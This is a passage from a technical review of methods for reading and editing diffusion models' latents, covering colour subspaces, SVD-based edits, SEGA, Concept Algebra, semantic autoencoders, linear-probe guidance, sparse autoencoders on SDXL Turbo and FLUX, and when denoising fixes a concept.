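*The Latent Color Subspace* (Pach, Bader and colleagues, 2026) found that three components explained all the variance among FLUX.1's latents for 400 flat colours. A small number was likely, since flat colours have only three degrees of freedom. The arrangement of the colours is more informative, with lightness running along one axis, hue given by the angle around it, and saturation by the distance from it.

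During generation, the colours start near grey and move outwards. To read them early, the team corrects each position's coordinates c for the average shift m_t and spread s_t at that step:

corrected c = (c − m_t) / s_t · s_final + m_final

After 10 of 50 steps, this method predicted the average colour of plain walls with an error of 9 on a standard scale of visible colour difference, compared with 23 for decoding z_t. However, the team had calculated m_t and s_t from the same wall pictures. On pictures of objects, both methods had an error of 13 at that step, and the decoder was more accurate at later steps. Decoding P_t would have been a stronger baseline than decoding z_t.

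The method changes a colour by moving the coordinates towards the target once, at step 9. When the prompt named no colour, FLUX produced the colour requested by a standard benchmark 9% of the time. The edit raised this to 72%, close to the 79% achieved by naming the colour in the prompt. It also preserved the objects' original outlines better than changing the prompt did.

Santamaria and colleagues instead decode P_t partway through generation, measure the object's colour, and have a small network predict the shift needed. They apply this shift inside the object's mask, weakening it over the remaining steps. When prompts specified one of a fine-grained set of colours by number, the method raised accuracy on FLUX from 6% to 81%, while NumColor, which changes the text input, reached 52%. On a second set of colours, NumColor was more accurate, with 48% against 43%. Large shifts still distorted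 the objects, as the channel tests would suggest.

### Splitting the noisy latent into patterns

Haas's team and Park's team apply singular value decomposition to a Jacobian. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition*, apply it to z_t itself. They treat each channel as a 64×64 matrix:

channel = U S Vᵀ = s_1 · u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 · u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + s_64 · u_64 v_64ᵀ

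Each term is a pattern made from one column profile u and one row profile v, and s is its strength. Changing the strength of a leading pattern early in generation altered broad attributes such as gender or pose, while changing it later altered finer ones such as the texture of a belt. But the attributes affected varied with the prompt and the latent, and copying a single pattern into another latent didn't transfer its attribute.

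The team's editing method therefore combines many patterns:

1. Generate with two prompts, such as "a photo of a male person" and "a photo of a young male person".
2. Take the original latent at step 800 of 1,000 and the target latent at step 500, where it is less noisy.
3. In each channel, keep the 32 strongest patterns of the original, and replace the other 32 with the strongest patterns of the target.
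4. Use a small trained network to set the 64 strengths.
5. Put the result in place of the original latent at step 800, and continue with the original prompt.

Training the network takes about five minutes on one graphics card. On four edits ("female", "male", "old" and "young"), the results matched the text better, as measured by CLIP, than those of Park's method or an ordinary change of prompt. The paper claims the lowest LPIPS on three of the four edits, but its table supports this for only two. For "female", LPIPS was 0.33, compared with 0.07 for Park's method.

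Users have to select suitable pairs of latents by hand, and the results are sensitive to the random seed. The noise level may explain this sensitivity. On Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, α_t is only about 0.04 at step 800, so roughly 96% of the latent's variance is noise. The strongest patterns at that step must depend heavily on the particular noise sample.

### Editing with a few entries of the noise estimate

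Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *SEGA*, edit the noise estimate instead. At each step, they run the denoiser with a description e of the edit, such as "glasses", and subtract the estimate for an empty prompt:

ψ = ε_θ(z_t, t, e) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)

The method keeps the entries of ψ with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero, multiplies by an edit strength, and adds the result to the usual guided estimate. Subtracting this result instead removes the concept. Keeping 1 to 5% of the entries is usually enough, which is 164 to 819 of the 16,384 values in Stable Diffusion, but changes of style need about 10%. A warm-up period can delay the edit to protect the composition.

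Using so few entries should limit interference between edits, since concepts that affect different parts of the picture will mostly use different entries. In a user study on generated faces, edits that added a single attribute succeeded in 95% of the cases on which most raters agreed. Adding glasses, a smile, curls and a beard together succeeded in 91%. A harder combination, which removed a smile and added make-up, a hat and a female appearance, succeeded in 76%.

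These results are compatible with Kwon's, although *SEGA* presents them as a refutation of Kwon's claim that the noise estimate is unsuitable for semantic editing. Kwon's team optimised a shift on one face and found that it distorted others. Brack and colleagues normally recompute ψ for every picture and step, and they report that a saved ψ works with other prompts only if the starting noise is the same. The noise estimate therefore works well for edits computed as each image is generated, but it is a poor place to look for reusable directions.

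### Treating a concept as a subspace

Adding ψ introduces a new value of a concept without removing the old one. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) replace the old value instead. Their theory uses the score, the direction in which a noisy image's probability increases fastest. The score is the noise estimate multiplied by −1/√(1 − α_t), so the software can work with noise estimates.

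To change the style of a picture, the method does the following at every step:

1. Run the denoiser on several prompts that differ only in style, such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style".
2. Subtract one of these estimates from the others. The differences span the style subspace, and Π is the projection onto it.
3. Combine the estimates for the original prompt and the new style:

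ε_edit = (I − Π) · ε_original + Π · ε_new

If style were the first of two coordinates, combining ε_original = (3, 1) and ε_new = (−2, 5) would give (−2, 1), with the style from the new prompt and everything else from the original.

A concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 dimensions, so the prompts "a man" and "a woman" are enough to define the subspace for a binary gender concept. Computing the subspace slows each step. A gender edit runs the denoiser five times per step instead of the usual two, once each for the empty, original and new prompts and the two that define the subspace.

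The team tested Concept Algebra on 49 unlikely combinations of content and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten people judged which method best kept both the content and the style. They chose Concept Algebra 48% of the time. Direct prompting and adding the estimates each got 16%, and the raters rejected all three pictures in the remaining 20%.

The theory assumes separability, meaning that each concept affects its own part of the image independently of the others. The probability of the image is then a product of one factor per concept, so its logarithm, and therefore the score, is a sum of one term per concept. Wang, Gui and colleagues give species and sex as a pair that violates this assumption. Antlers distinguish male from female deer but not men from women, so no part of the image represents sex independently of species. The method failed on this pair, as the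 theory predicts.

Even if the sum is valid, the subspaces may not be at right angles. If they aren't, replacing everything in the style subspace also replaces some of the content. Using a new prompt with similar content reduces this error.

In *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) looked for a way to detect failures of separability. They treated cuisine as the style and ingredients as the content, and projected the denoiser's outputs for many prompts onto the cuisine subspace. They measured how cleanly the points grouped by cuisine with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, before and after removing each ingredient's average and spread. A large rise after the removal means that the ingredients had been shifting the cuisine coordinates.

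| Prompts | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| "[ingredient] in [region] cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| "food in [region] cuisine made with [ingredient]" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Regional foods, with bread changed to Japanese cuisine | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Cooking techniques, raw chicken | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Rewording the prompt removed most of the interference for common ingredients. Foods with strong regional associations remained a problem, and editing bread produced sushi with a bread-like texture. The problem in the last row has a different cause. The score is low both times, so the subspace hardly distinguishes the techniques, and the pictures barely changed.

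Some edits changed the surroundings instead of the food, for example by adding chopsticks. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the denoiser's output may emphasise texture over meaning, and that a single example prompt per cuisine may exaggerate stereotypes. Using several varied prompts per cuisine would be a simple way to test the second explanation.

### Training the autoencoder for meaning

All these methods treat the autoencoder as fixed. By 2025, researchers were increasingly training autoencoders to produce codes that are easier to interpret, or replacing the encoder with a pretrained vision model.

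The Geometric Autoencoder of Liu and colleagues takes the first approach. Its encoder learns to reconstruct pictures while matching features from DINOv2. These features have 1,024 numbers per position, so a separately trained network first compresses them to 32. With 32 numbers per position, a linear probe on the resulting codes reached 69.4% on ImageNet, compared with 43.1% for VA-VAE, an earlier semantic autoencoder of the same size. With 64 numbers per position, the probe reached 78.3%.

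Probe accuracy depends heavily on where training applies the DINOv2 features. In a pilot study, accuracy was 20.9% when the encoder's wide features were matched to DINOv2's before compression, and 63.2% when the compressed code was matched directly. Semantic information in the wide features can evidently be lost in compression.

### Guiding a generator with a linear probe

Representation autoencoders take the second approach. They keep a pretrained vision encoder fixed and train only a decoder to turn its features back into pictures. The diffusion model generates features that are already easy to read with linear probes. Wang, Morano and colleagues use this property to steer generation in *Linear Probes Can Guide* (November 2026).

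A probe trained on clean features would normally be unreliable on noisy ones. The team applies it to the clean estimate instead, which is ideally an average over the possible clean features Z. For a linear probe r,

r(average of Z) = average of r(Z)

If two equally likely pictures have cat scores of 2 and −1, the linear probe gives 0.5 on their average, which is also their average score. A nonlinear readout generally lacks this property. For example, averaging the squared scores gives 2.5, while squaring the score of the average picture gives 0.25. The property also holds for ordinary latents, but a linear probe can read little class information from them.

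Pushing the features straight along the probe's direction can raise the score without changing the decoded picture. The team calls this probe hacking, and Ding's failed attempt to turn the camera was similar. Their solution, Fit-Path, moves the noisy features z_t a distance τ along the probe direction u and runs the denoiser f again:

correction ∝ f(z_t + τu) − f(z_t)

The denoiser thereby also adjusts features that usually change with the requested one. The table compares the methods on DINOv3 features. Separate networks measured success on the decoded pictures, and the hacking column shows how much the guiding model overestimated that success on average.

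| Method | Class | Attributes | Foreground shape | Keypoints | Hacking | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.1 | 15.2 | 27.4 | 16.0 | – | 4.6 |
| Best overall pixel-based method | 31.0 | 35.8 | 38.6 | 52.7 | 31.6 | 16.5 |
| Classifier trained on noisy features | 92.2 | 72.9 | 44.9 | 89.8 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Linear probe, direct push | 93.6 | 94.5 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 19.1 | 5.1 |
| Linear probe, Fit-Path | 90.2 | 92.7 | 76.8 | 90.0 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

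The direct push worked slightly better for properties of the whole picture, while Fit-Path was much better at controlling shapes and positions. Stronger control lowered a combined score for image precision and keeping the original class, from 81.4 without guidance to 72.8 with Fit-Path.

Control also depended on what information could be read from the encoder's features. With features from MAE, a masked autoencoder, class accuracy was only 47.5%, but keypoint accuracy was 87.4%. The team reused the guidance strengths tuned for DINOv3, so tuning them for MAE might raise its scores.

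### Does a more readable latent give better pictures?

Easier control doesn't necessarily mean better pictures. The results of Liu and colleagues can be used to compare probe accuracy directly with the quality of generated pictures. The FID values below are for diffusion models trained for 80 epochs and sampled without guidance. The first four rows use autoencoders with a shorter training run and differ only in the weight on matching DINOv2. VTP-L is a competing autoencoder trained jointly for recognition and reconstruction.

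| Autoencoder | Numbers per position | Probe accuracy | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, weight 0 | 32 | 5.7% | 12.55 |
| Geometric, weight 0.5 | 32 | 63.5% | 2.35 |
| Geometric, weight 1 | 32 | 69.2% | 2.36 |
| Geometric, weight 2 | 32 | 71.4% | 2.45 |
| Geometric, full training | 32 | 69.4% | 1.82 |
| Geometric, full training | 64 | 78.3% | 1.96 |
| VTP-L | 64 | 73.9% | 2.81 |

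Adding some semantic training made the pictures much better. It also improved reconstruction, so readability may not explain the whole gain. Raising the weight of the semantic training above 0.5 increased probe accuracy by another 8 points but made the pictures slightly worse. VTP-L's codes were more readable than those of the fully trained 32-number autoencoder, but its FID was a point higher.

Liu's team attributes VTP-L's result to its decoder, whose reconstructions get much worse when the codes contain small errors. A diffusion model never generates perfect codes, so the decoder has to tolerate some error. The team's experiments support this explanation. Training the 32-number autoencoder with four times as much noise in its codes worsened the FID of its reconstructions from 0.37 to 0.57, but improved the FID of generated pictures from 2.58 to 2.32.

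## Splitting activations into many concepts with sparse autoencoders

Most of the methods so far look for one attribute at a time, or for a few dozen perpendicular directions. A layer with 1,280 channels can have at most 1,280 perpendicular directions, but it may represent many more concepts than that. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of overlapping directions from unlabeled activations, since it doesn't require them to be perpendicular.

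### More concepts than channels

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a mathematical result on how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space. In d dimensions, there are at least exp(dε²/8) vectors of length 1 whose pairwise dot products don't exceed ε. For d = 1,280 and ε = 0.3, that is about 1.8 million directions, all at least 72° apart.

Storing more concepts than there are dimensions causes interference. If one concept is present at strength 1 and its direction has a dot product of 0.3 with a second concept's direction, the reading for the second concept is 0.3 even when that concept is absent. A network can tolerate a few such errors but not hundreds at once, so it can pack in extra concepts only if few of them occur together. This is plausible for pictures, since any one patch shows very few of the things a model can draw.

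Researchers call this idea the superposition hypothesis. It would also explain why a single channel often responds to several unrelated things, since each channel would contribute to many concept directions.

### How the autoencoder works

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, use a common version called the TopK autoencoder:

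z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation at one position of a feature map. W_enc gives every feature a score, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the dictionary vector for one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the dictionary vectors, weighted by the remaining scores, plus an offset b. Training adjusts both matrices and b to reduce the squared error between x and x̂.

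Suppose x has only two values, b = (1, 1) and k = 1. The four dictionary vectors are (1, 0) for fur, (0, 1) for grass, (−1, 0) for metal and (0, −1) for water, and W_enc uses the same vectors. For x = (1.2, 3.0), the calculation is:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract b | (0.2, 2.0) |
| Scores for fur, grass, metal, water | 0.2, 2.0, −0.2, −2.0 |
| After ReLU | 0.2, 2.0, 0, 0 |
| After TopK | 0, 2.0, 0, 0 |
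| Reconstruction | 2.0 · (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (1.0, 3.0) |

The autoencoder represents this position as grass at strength 2 and loses a faint trace of fur. Four concepts fit into two dimensions here because fur and metal rarely occur at the same position. If both were present, their vectors would cancel out.

If fur and grass are both present at strength 2, then x − b = (2, 2), and an autoencoder with k = 1 can keep only one. Either raising k to 2 or adding a fifth dictionary vector, (0.71, 0.71), solves this. The added vector reconstructs the pair with a single feature. Training rewards good reconstruction from few features, so the autoencoder may learn a vector for a common combination even if the network represents the two concepts separately.

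### Choices before training

Surkov's team studied SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL trained to make a picture in one to four steps. Text enters its U-Net through 11 transformer blocks. The team switched off each block in turn and kept the four with the largest effect on the picture: down.2.1 in the encoder, mid.0 at the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the decoder. They trained an autoencoder with 5,120 features for each block, using 384 million activation vectors from 1.5 million prompts.

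A sparse autoencoder can encode a block's full output or only the update that the block adds to the residual stream, which is a running sum. Surkov and colleagues encode the update because they wanted to know what each block does, and the full output also includes everything that earlier blocks contributed. Encoding the output makes more sense for finding out what information is available at a given depth. *CASL*, for example, encodes the whole bottleneck activation.

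Tinaz and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each step they study. This lets each one specialise, but feature 1722 at one step is then unrelated to feature 1722 at another. *SAeUron* (2025) trains one autoencoder on many steps. *CASL* and TIDE, a method for diffusion transformers, also use a shared autoencoder, but give it the step number. Surkov's team trained only on images generated in one step, and found that the same features still explained most of the variance in four-step SDXL Turbo and in ordinary SDXL.

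In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) encode the activations from all steps together. Much of each activation is predictable from the previous step, so they subtract a linear prediction and encode what remains. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, their autoencoder explained 31% of the variance in the unpredicted changes, compared with 18% for one trained on the raw sequence, but only 47% of the variance in the raw activations, compared with 58%. The subtraction is therefore useful for studying what changes between steps, but not for reproducing the activations.

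Tinaz and colleagues used separate sparse autoencoders to encode Stable Diffusion 1.4's activations from the two passes of classifier-free guidance, one with the real prompt and one with an empty prompt. The autoencoders explained up to 65% of the variance in activations with the real prompt and up to 78% with the empty prompt. Both maxima occurred in a decoder block at the first step. However, the features from the real prompt better predicted where objects would appear.

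The two passes also matter for editing. Suppose that adding a feature shifts the denoiser's noise estimate by δ in either pass. With a guidance weight of 7.5, the guided estimate changes as follows:

| Where the feature goes | Change in the guided estimate |
|---|---|
| Added to both passes | δ |
| Added to the prompted pass only | 7.5 δ |
| Added to the prompted pass, subtracted from the other | 14 δ |

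This fits what Surkov's team saw in SDXL. Adding a tiger-texture feature to both passes had no visible effect, even at double strength. The feature worked best when they added it to one pass and subtracted it from the other.

### Why editors add the vector instead of decoding

The obvious way to edit is to encode an activation, change one entry of z, and decode. But the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so decoding alters the picture even if z stays the same. Surkov and colleagues measured this by replacing a block's update with its reconstruction:

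| Block | Features | k | Variance explained | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 640 | 5 | 56.0% | 0.338 |
| down.2.1 | 5,120 | 5 | 67.8% | 0.304 |
| down.2.1 | 5,120 | 20 | 78.8% | 0.219 |
| up.0.1 | 5,120 | 20 | 74.2% | 0.110 |

More features and a larger k reduce the damage. In the last two rows, the reconstruction of up.0.1 explains less variance than the other block's but changes the picture only half as much, so explained variance can't predict which block's reconstruction will do more damage.

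To avoid this, the team adds a multiple of the feature's dictionary vector f to the original update:

new update = update + A · f

A sets the strength at each position, and a negative value weakens the feature. Everything that the autoencoder can't reconstruct stays in place.

### Naming the features

To name each feature, Surkov's team showed GPT-4o, a model that processes text and images, some pictures that didn't activate the feature, some that activated it to increasing degrees, and the ones that activated it most. For the down.2.1 block, this produced names such as "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". The team found the names unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, whose features have subtler effects.

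A name based mostly on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. To test the names for down.2.1, the team took the 100 prompts closest to each name and generated pictures from them. On average, the named feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% of random ones, so the names are clearly informative. The feature may have stayed off in the other 40% because some names are too broad or because SDXL Turbo ignored some prompts.

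*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that the names given to features scored much lower on random text than on a mixture of random text and the text that activated each feature most strongly, though they still beat the baselines. A fair test of a feature's name in a diffusion model should therefore include pictures from the feature's whole range of activation.

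Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, had one model describe each feature of FLUX.1 and then judge whether single pictures matched the description. Sparse features generally scored higher than the network's neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. The team used the strongest examples and left open whether the descriptions reflected simple properties such as colour.

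Tinaz and colleagues avoid using language models to name features because these can miscount objects or report ones that aren't there. Instead, they run object detection and segmentation on 40,000 generated pictures, and give a feature an object's name if the feature's active area and the object's mask have an intersection over union above 0.5. This also checks that the feature is active in the right place. But the method only works for objects that the segmentation model can detect, and it can't name features for lighting or style because these have no outline to match.

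Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, search for features by text instead of naming them. For each feature, they take the 64 image patches that activate it most and average their vectors from SigLIP 2, an image and text encoder similar to CLIP. They then match a user's text to the feature whose average is closest to the text's vector. A search for "red dress" can return a feature for dresses of any colour, so they also subtract the vector for "dress" from the query.

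### What the blocks of SDXL Turbo do

Switching off down.2.1 changed the size, orientation and framing of objects, which suggests that it controls composition. Without up.0.1, pictures lost most of their colour and texture. Switching off up.0.0 mostly affected local details. Switching off mid.0, the bottleneck, had effects too subtle to describe, whereas in Kwon's face models the bottleneck was the best place to edit.

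Surkov and colleagues then looked for these roles in the features. The table gives averages over the features of each block.

| Block | Similarity of pictures that share a feature | The same for neurons | Texture score | Colour spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 86 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 85 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 86 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 74 |

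The similarities are CLIP scores, which are 0.57 for random pairs of pictures and 0.89 for pictures from the same prompt. In down.2.1, the first 50 principal components score 0.66, about the same as neurons, so sparse features are more specific than either baseline.

The texture score compares the word "texture" with a picture generated from an empty prompt with one feature active. Photographs of real textures score 0.18. Colour spread measures how much the colours vary within a feature's active area. Features in up.0.1 have the highest texture score and the lowest colour spread, as expected from its proposed role.

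Edits with up.0.1 were also more local. When the team strongly suppressed a feature, the average colour change was 125 inside its active area and 27 outside, compared with 148 and 116 for down.2.1. (The paper's caption has inside and outside the other way round, but its text and example pictures support this reading.)

### Scoring the edits against simple baselines

To measure how well features can edit pictures, the team built a benchmark called RIEBench from 296 pairs of prompts, which they checked by hand. One pair asks for a cute bunny and a cute pig. An edit works like this:

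1. Generate both pictures from the same starting noise, and segment the animal in each.
2. Average each feature's activation inside the two masks.
3. Rank the features by how much larger their share of the total activation is in the pig than in the bunny.
4. Generate the bunny again, adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features.

A good edit raises the CLIP similarity to the pig prompt while keeping the LPIPS distance from the bunny picture small. The team compared sparse features with neurons and with a simple steering baseline, which adds the pig's whole update inside its mask and subtracts the bunny's. At the same LPIPS distance, sparse features gave higher CLIP similarity in eight of the nine edit categories. The exception was deleting objects, where the object often reappeared elsewhere.

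The steering baseline was still highly effective. The sparse edit approaches this baseline as it transfers more features, because together the features add up to most of the update. The main benefit of the autoencoder is therefore that an editor can transfer only a few features.

Among the features selected by the ranking, those from the up.0.1 block were the most common in edits to colour, material, background and style, and those from up.0.0 were the most common in the other categories. Few came from down.2.1, so the evidence for that block's role in composition comes mainly from switching it off and from example pictures.

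Xu and colleagues compared single features with a similar baseline on 1,000 edits, such as turning a table into a wooden one. Their baseline direction is the difference between the activations of the original and target pictures, while the single feature needs only a text query. On SANA-Sprint, a one-step diffusion transformer, the best autoencoder achieved 86% of the baseline's gain in similarity to the text, but it changed the rest of the picture slightly more (LPIPS of 0.166 versus 0.147).

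These gains are probably overstated, because the team used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to score the results. For each picture, they also reported the result at the edit strength that scored best. A random direction could score above zero under the same rule, but the main results don't include one for comparison.

### Matching features to chosen concepts

All these studies train the autoencoder first and look for meanings afterwards. *CASL* starts from a concept such as smiling and finds the features that produce it:

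1. Train an autoencoder on the bottleneck activations of a face model. It uses a penalty on large activations instead of TopK, and expands 512 channels into 65,536 features.
2. For each concept, train a linear map from the features to an editing shift, Δh = W z + b, with the same kind of CLIP loss as Asyrp and 1,000 photographs.
3. Rank the features by the size of their weights in W, and edit with the highest-ranked one.

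The main measure, the editing precision ratio, comes from a classifier of facial attributes:

ratio = average change in the target attribute / average change in all the other attributes

The table shows results for smiles on 32 photographs, with the ratio calculated from four classifiers. Identity is the similarity to the original person, measured by a face-recognition network. Concept Sliders trains small additions to the model's weights, MasaCtrl alters self-attention, and SwiftEdit edits from text in one step.

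| Method | Ratio, ResNet18 | Ratio, MobileNetV2 | Ratio, VGG16 | Ratio, ViT | LPIPS | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, reconstruction only | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 0.169 | 0.943 |
| BoundaryDiffusion | 1.23 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.251 | 0.564 |
| Asyrp | 3.20 | 3.49 | 3.74 | 2.37 | 0.358 | 0.238 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.95 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 0.487 | 0.540 |
| MasaCtrl | 1.69 | 1.67 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 0.678 | 0.193 |
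| SwiftEdit | 3.36 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 2.43 | 0.251 | 0.358 |
| *CASL* | 4.47 | 3.24 | 3.63 | 2.37 | 0.243 | 0.566 |

The paper's main results use ResNet18, the only one of the four classifiers under which *CASL* has the best ratio for all five attributes tested. Under the other three, SwiftEdit has the best ratio for smiles. Some of *CASL*'s leads under ResNet18 are also small. For blond hair, *CASL* scored 1.39 and SwiftEdit 1.30, with a standard error of about 0.2 for each, if the published spreads are standard deviations over the 32 photographs. The paper advises using the ratio only to compare methods under a single classifier, but the best method can still depend on which classifier is chosen.

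The evidence for *CASL* is stronger on preservation. Its smile edits had the lowest LPIPS and kept the person far more recognisable than those of Asyrp, which edits the same layer with a similar loss. But for edits that made people look young, BoundaryDiffusion changed the picture less than *CASL*, and Concept Sliders preserved identity better. The comparison with Asyrp isn't entirely even, because the Asyrp baseline had only 100 training photographs. Concept Sliders and MasaCtrl ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their scores also reflect a different base model.

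Even after this matching, smiling is spread across several features. A linear classifier detected smiles with 67% accuracy using only the top-ranked feature, 95% using the top eight and 99% using the top 16. Yet editing with more features lowered the precision ratio, so the top feature is useful for editing even though it doesn't fully represent smiling. The paper describes the shift both as a single addition and as one repeated from step 999 to step 500, so anyone repeating the work will have to choose when to apply it.

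### Dead, split and unstable features

A dictionary can have thousands of features and use very few of them. When Shabalin and colleagues first trained autoencoders on the running sum of FLUX.1, over 99% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never activated. The autoencoders still explained more than 60% of the variance.

This happens when a few directions vary far more than the rest. If one of 3,072 directions has a variance of 10,000 and the others each have a variance of 1, that one direction accounts for 77% of the total. Rescaling the directions to equal variance reduced the share of dead features to below 30%. One of the 150 autoencoders that Xu and colleagues compared explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features in use. Subtracting the average activation before encoding usually brought more features into use.

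Another remedy is an extra training loss that makes inactive features predict whatever the active ones failed to reconstruct. Surkov's team used this loss and found no dead features. Explained variance means little unless we also know what share of the features is in use.

The size of the dictionary also affects what a feature means. A small dictionary may have one feature for dogs, while a larger one may have separate features for breeds, or add features for common combinations like the fur and grass in the toy example. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), a study of self-driving models, handles this with nested dictionaries, in which a small set of features covers general concepts and larger sets add more specific ones.

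Tinaz and colleagues often found several features covering the same object, such as the food in a bowl. Other features were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. The team suspects that the autoencoder uses these to reach the required k active features when it can't find enough meaningful ones. Lowering k would be a simple test.

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two autoencoders with different starting weights shared only some of their features, and that smaller dictionaries shared more. Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. A dictionary is therefore one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the model's concepts. Training a second autoencoder with different starting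 weights shows which features are stable.

### Would an untrained network do as well?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built synthetic data from known features to check which ones autoencoders recovered. Three of the four leading designs found only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. In further experiments, random baselines scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72).

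*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can produce features that score about as well for naming as those from trained models. One explanation is that the input already consists of sparse, nameable parts, and a random network largely preserves them. The same could happen with images, since patches of grass and sky look different before any training. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering language models, so the negative results may not apply to every use.

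Surkov's baselines (neurons, principal components and random pairs of pictures) don't rule out this explanation. A direct test would be to pass the same noisy latents through a copy of the U-Net with random weights, train an autoencoder on those activations, and name its features from the same finished pictures. If these names fitted as well as those from the trained U-Net, the names would be weak evidence of what the denoiser had learned. A randomised U-Net can't generate pictures, so testing edits requires a different control, such as the random vectors that Kwon's team used.

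## Finding out when in denoising a concept is fixed

The effect of an edit depends on the denoising steps at which it is made. Chen's team moved objects by changing the activations at the first five of 15 steps, and Asyrp stops editing a smile about halfway through the run. To choose these steps, researchers need to know when the model fixes each part of the picture. They have to find out separately when a concept becomes readable inside the network, when it appears in the model's output, and when it can no longer be edited, because each of these may happen later than the one before.

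### Three questions and how to test them

| Question | Test | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| When can a probe read the concept from the activations? | Train a probe at each step to predict a property of the finished picture | Crediting the activations with what the prompt already gives away |
| When does the clean-image estimate show it? | Decode P_t at each step and run a detector on it | Using a detector that fails on blurry pictures |
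| When is it too late to change it? | Alter the run at each step, finish it, and look for a change in the concept | Altering the late steps too weakly |

To answer the last question, a researcher can push the activations or the noisy image towards another outcome, as editing methods do, or leave the noisy image alone and change only the random noise used in later steps. In a cloning test, the researcher makes two copies of x_t partway through a run, finishes denoising each with different random noise, and checks whether the two pictures share the concept. In a noise-and-denoise test, the researcher adds noise to a finished picture up to step t, denoises it, and compares the new picture with the old one.

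Cloning shows whether ordinary randomness can still change the concept, but a strong push might change it much later in denoising. With DDIM, cloning doesn't work because both copies produce the same picture, although a push can still alter it. A result such as "layout is fixed by step 700" therefore means little unless the sampler and the kind of change are stated.

### Coarse, content and clean-up stages

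*Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examines at which noise levels a model learns the most. The researchers added noise to photographs of faces and measured LPIPS distances between the noisy versions. With heavy noise, two copies of one photograph were about as far apart as copies of two different photographs. The gap between these two distances grew as the signal-to-noise ratio, α_t / (1 − α_t), rose from 0.01 to 1.

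They then ran a noise-and-denoise test on a trained model and divided the noise levels into three stages. The table converts the stage boundaries to the noise-to-signal ratio r and to steps on the common linear schedule.

| Stage | Signal-to-noise ratio | r | Steps (of 1,000) | What the new picture shares with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Below 0.01 | Above 10 | 1,000 to about 675 | Little beyond the overall colours |
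| Content | 0.01 to 1 | 10 to 1 | About 675 to 260 | Recognisable content |
| Clean-up | Above 1 | Below 1 | About 260 to 0 | Nearly everything |

The boundaries are approximate, because the team chose round numbers after looking at a curve and a few example pictures. They also depend on resolution. If a picture's width and height double, the same face covers four times as many pixels. Averaging each group of four pixels halves the noise, so the face stays recognisable at twice the value of r.

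Choi's team used the stages to give less weight to nearly clean images during training. This improved the FID on all five datasets in their main comparison, for example from 7.86 to 6.92 on a large set of faces. The result supports the idea that the model learns little about content from the clean-up stage, but the team didn't test when an edit stops working.

### Layout and style in Stable Diffusion

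Tinaz and colleagues studied both reading and changing in Stable Diffusion 1.4, over 50 DDIM steps. They measure time from t = 1 for pure noise to t = 0 for the finished picture. Their sparse autoencoder features come with lists of object names, which they used to predict where objects would appear:

1. Find the most active features at each position of a feature map.
2. Turn the names attached to those features into a word vector for that position.
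3. Compare it with the word vector of a noun from the prompt, such as "church".
4. Mark the positions where the two are similar enough as the predicted mask.

The test used 5,000 new prompts. At the first step, masks predicted from the bottleneck had an average intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.26 with the labels, which were masks that a segmentation model drew on the finished pictures. The clean-image estimate shows nothing recognisable at that step. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle step, which suggests that the layout was largely settled by then. Imperfect labels may have caused part of this levelling, because the predicted masks at the last step were often better than the labels.

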